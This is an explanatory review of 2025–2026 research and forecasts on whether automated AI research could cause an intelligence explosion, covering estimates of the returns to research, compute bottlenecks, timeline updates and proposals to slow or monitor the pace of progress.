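*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines how likely automated research is to cause an "intelligence explosion", an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

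### The condition for acceleration

The loop can also fade, because the easy improvements run out and each further one takes more work. Economists compare the two effects with a ratio, r:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

Software efficiency doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to reach the same ability. Research input is the work that goes into finding such improvements. If r is 1.4, each doubling of research input brings 1.4 doublings of efficiency.

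If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. Progress speeds up if that extra research brings more than one further doubling (r above 1), and slows down if it brings less than one (r below 1).

Chan and colleagues work through a case where r is about 1.4. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency, and find that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The table adds two cases with a lower r.

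| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ninth | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.4 years |
| 0.7 | 4.5 months | 5.5 | 6.8 | 24 | 9 years |

After nine doublings at an r of 1.4, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so what used to take a year takes about five weeks. But r can't stay at 1.4 forever, since infinitely many doublings would then fit into 19 months. As software approaches physical limits, r must fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

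The calculation also leaves out delays. By the third doubling, each step is shorter than a large training run, which can take three months or more today. A company would then have to keep improving existing models or make training much faster. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach can go.

### How large is r?

The value of 1.4 comes from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three areas of AI research. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three areas the 90% interval includes values below 1, in one case down to 0.38. They used a crude measure of research labour, the number of people who had published in each area.

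Their figures also imply that, on average, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd because extra researchers normally duplicate some of each other's work. A likely explanation is that computing power was growing over the same period, so the calculation counts gains from chips as gains from researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r too high, but they also list omissions that would make it too low, such as improvements to models after their initial training.

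Some methods work better the more computing power a company uses. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the objection that such methods inflate estimates of r, because companies have been enlarging their training runs while measuring their progress, and the same discoveries would have been worth less with a fixed stock of chips. He replies that the distortion is small if companies measure progress every few months, as he guesses they do. He illustrates the correction with invented numbers for models a year apart. Holding computing power constant reduces the gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which would lower r by about a quarter. More frequent measurement would make the correction smaller, but a correction of this size would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

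In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r at 1, on the boundary, assuming that efficiency and research input both triple every year. They also cite estimates that efficiency grows by as much as tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1.

All these values describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain the acceleration while people still do part of the work. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If r is 1, the acceleration sustains itself if those points double research productivity, which takes a gain of 15% per point. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so 4.5 points would make research about 1.5 times as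 productive. By that estimate, the loop was adding to progress but could not yet keep it accelerating. They think the gain per point has been rising, and they made their estimate in September, before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

Better software strengthens the loop by getting more AI research out of each chip and by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two effects. More efficient copies can't help with a task that no copy can do, so as long as research needs people, efficiency alone can speed it up only to a limit.

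An acceleration could also be brief, if AI improves only some of the steps in building a model or if those steps can be improved only up to a limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so an acceleration might occur in coding and mathematics but do little for the wider economy.

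### Do more AI researchers need more chips?

The estimates of r mostly leave out the chips that researchers need for experiments. One side of the dispute holds that a shortage of chips would soon stop extra AI workers from helping, because their ideas would have to wait to be tested. The other side expects AI to choose experiments so well, and make them so small, that it would get far more out of the same chips.

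Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. In their main model, each could easily replace the other. In a second model, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest training runs, the elasticity was close to zero, which would make extra labour almost useless without extra chips.

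The results conflict, even with the same spending records, because nobody knows how big a useful experiment has to be. Suppose a company gets 100 times as many research chips, and its largest training run also grows 100-fold. The company can run 100 times as many experiments if a useful one stays the same size, but no more than before if each has to be 1% of the size of the largest run.

More efficient software may not end the shortage either. It lets a given experiment run on fewer chips, but it also makes the largest models more advanced, so experiments that have to keep up with them need as many chips as ever. But researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure how much the shortage holds back research by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour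 and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

In March 2024, the research organisation Forethought put a similar question to five current or former employees of leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). It asked them to imagine 30 AI copies replacing each employee at their company, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The copies would have their own chips, and computing power for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate.

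| Researcher | AI progress in the scenario | Speed-up | Effect of using smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 | 2 to 2.5 times | Experiments 5% faster |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | 3.3 times | Larger than the effect of removing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 | 20 times | Experiments 10 times faster |
| 4 | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 times | "Massively" faster |
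| 5 | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 times | Experiments 15–20% faster |

Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. They disagreed about how far small experiments could replace large ones, since some methods fail on small models but work on large ones. One gave the example of training with human feedback, which works on GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

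Even the lowest answers are well above zero gain, so none of the five thought that labour is useless without more chips. But most answers are lower than Kwa's formula for converting researcher uplift into research speed-up would suggest. The formula raises labour to the power 0.55, so thinking 30 times as fast gives a speed-up of 6.5 if the extra copies add nothing, and 42 if they add their full share. Five people is a tiny sample, though, and Forethought found them through its own contacts, who probably expect faster progress than most researchers do. They also answered before coding agents were very useful, so they had little experience of what AI labour can do.

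Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. But he also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

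Those statements are compatible, because final training runs use only a small part of a company's chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its research computing power on final training runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments. Better algorithms may have driven progress, but companies used enormous numbers of chips to find them. Kaplan's figures are therefore evidence against the idea that progress requires ever larger training runs, but they don't show that AI could have found the same algorithms with fewer experiments.

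### What the forecasts assume

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

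METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced the forecasters most. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these estimates, the forecasters calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They then tried several forecasting methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Does it include the loop? |
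|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend the trend in automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 | No |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 | No |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 | Yes |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 | Yes |

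Even the methods that ignore the loop give dates in 2027 or 2028, so the forecast depends less on the loop than on recent trends continuing until AI can replace people altogether. Some of these trends are steep. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But the last part of the work may be the hardest to automate. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, those that hadn't seen the human solution achieved at most 15% of its gain.

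The feedback loop matters more for what happens afterwards. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If the acceleration came from a one-off change in training methods, as nostalgebraist suggested, there is no reason to expect it to compound. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli thinks, the starting figure would also fall from 1.7 to 1.5 or lower.

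Two founders of Google DeepMind have given dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Demis Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Shane Legg sees a 65% chance of what he calls "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both forecasts are about broad ability, and a company could automate AI research before it had a system with that breadth, so they don't conflict with the AI Futures Project's dates.

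Anthropic has described three possible futures without giving dates or probabilities. In the first, which it considers unlikely, progress stalls because research judgement does not improve with scale or because chips and energy run short. In the second, which it thinks most likely, AI does most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results, so gains compound but human review limits the pace. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and the supply of computing power determines how fast. Whether the second or the third happens depends on whether AI acquires good research judgement. The dispute over experiments bears on how fast the third could go.

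The most sceptical forecasts often don't address whether AI will speed up its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect AI to take decades to change the economy because they think it will be adopted slowly. They could be right even if AI research accelerates sharply.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters have had to move their dates both earlier and later. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* in April, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. That August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been only somewhat faster than its historical rate. He had seen reasonable arguments that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5's was 2.3 hours. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026)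 calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to 75% in July.

By then their forecasts were getting shorter again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to cut his estimate of the time horizon such an AI would need from three years to one. That estimate was largely guesswork, and in August the project began using other measures too, such as how much AI speeds up engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that it was unclear whether any time horizon would be long enough to show that AI could replace engineers.

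METR's report, published less than three months later, didn't fit the improved model's forecast either. Even the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November. Either the model was badly wrong or the 1.7 figure is too high. The February 2027 date comes from keeping only the rare runs of this model that reached 1.7, so it deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations.

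### Proposals to slow the loop

If the loop sped up within months, governments would have little time to respond, so several recent proposals would slow it or make it easier to observe. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI performs and how fast their models improve. Governments could also limit how much models' abilities may increase within a given period. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favours.

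Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would agree not to go beyond each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures and wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so a company could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at AI research without lowering its pretraining loss.

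*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting computing power instead. Companies would publish audited figures on how they use their chips and devote at most 15% of their computing power to making models more capable. In the proposal's example, a company starts at 64%. By the formula that Kwa used, a cut from 64% to 15% would roughly halve the pace of research if labour stayed the same. The slowdown would be greater if AI did much of the work, because the cap would also cover the chips that run the AI researchers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they consider too little by itself.

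Such a cap needs a definition of research that makes models more capable, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe their work as something else. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose counting doubtful cases against the limit, because they think wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than exempting work that speeds up progress.

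Verification is harder. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Kaplan's figures add to the difficulty. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user worries that if leading models need fewer than 10^26 operations, groups with unmonitored chips could soon train dangerous ones. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its 2026 models, so the largest may have used more. An audit of a company's total research computing power would still detect most of its work, because experiments use far more chips than final training runs. But it would miss a group that copied the resulting methods and trained a single model elsewhere.
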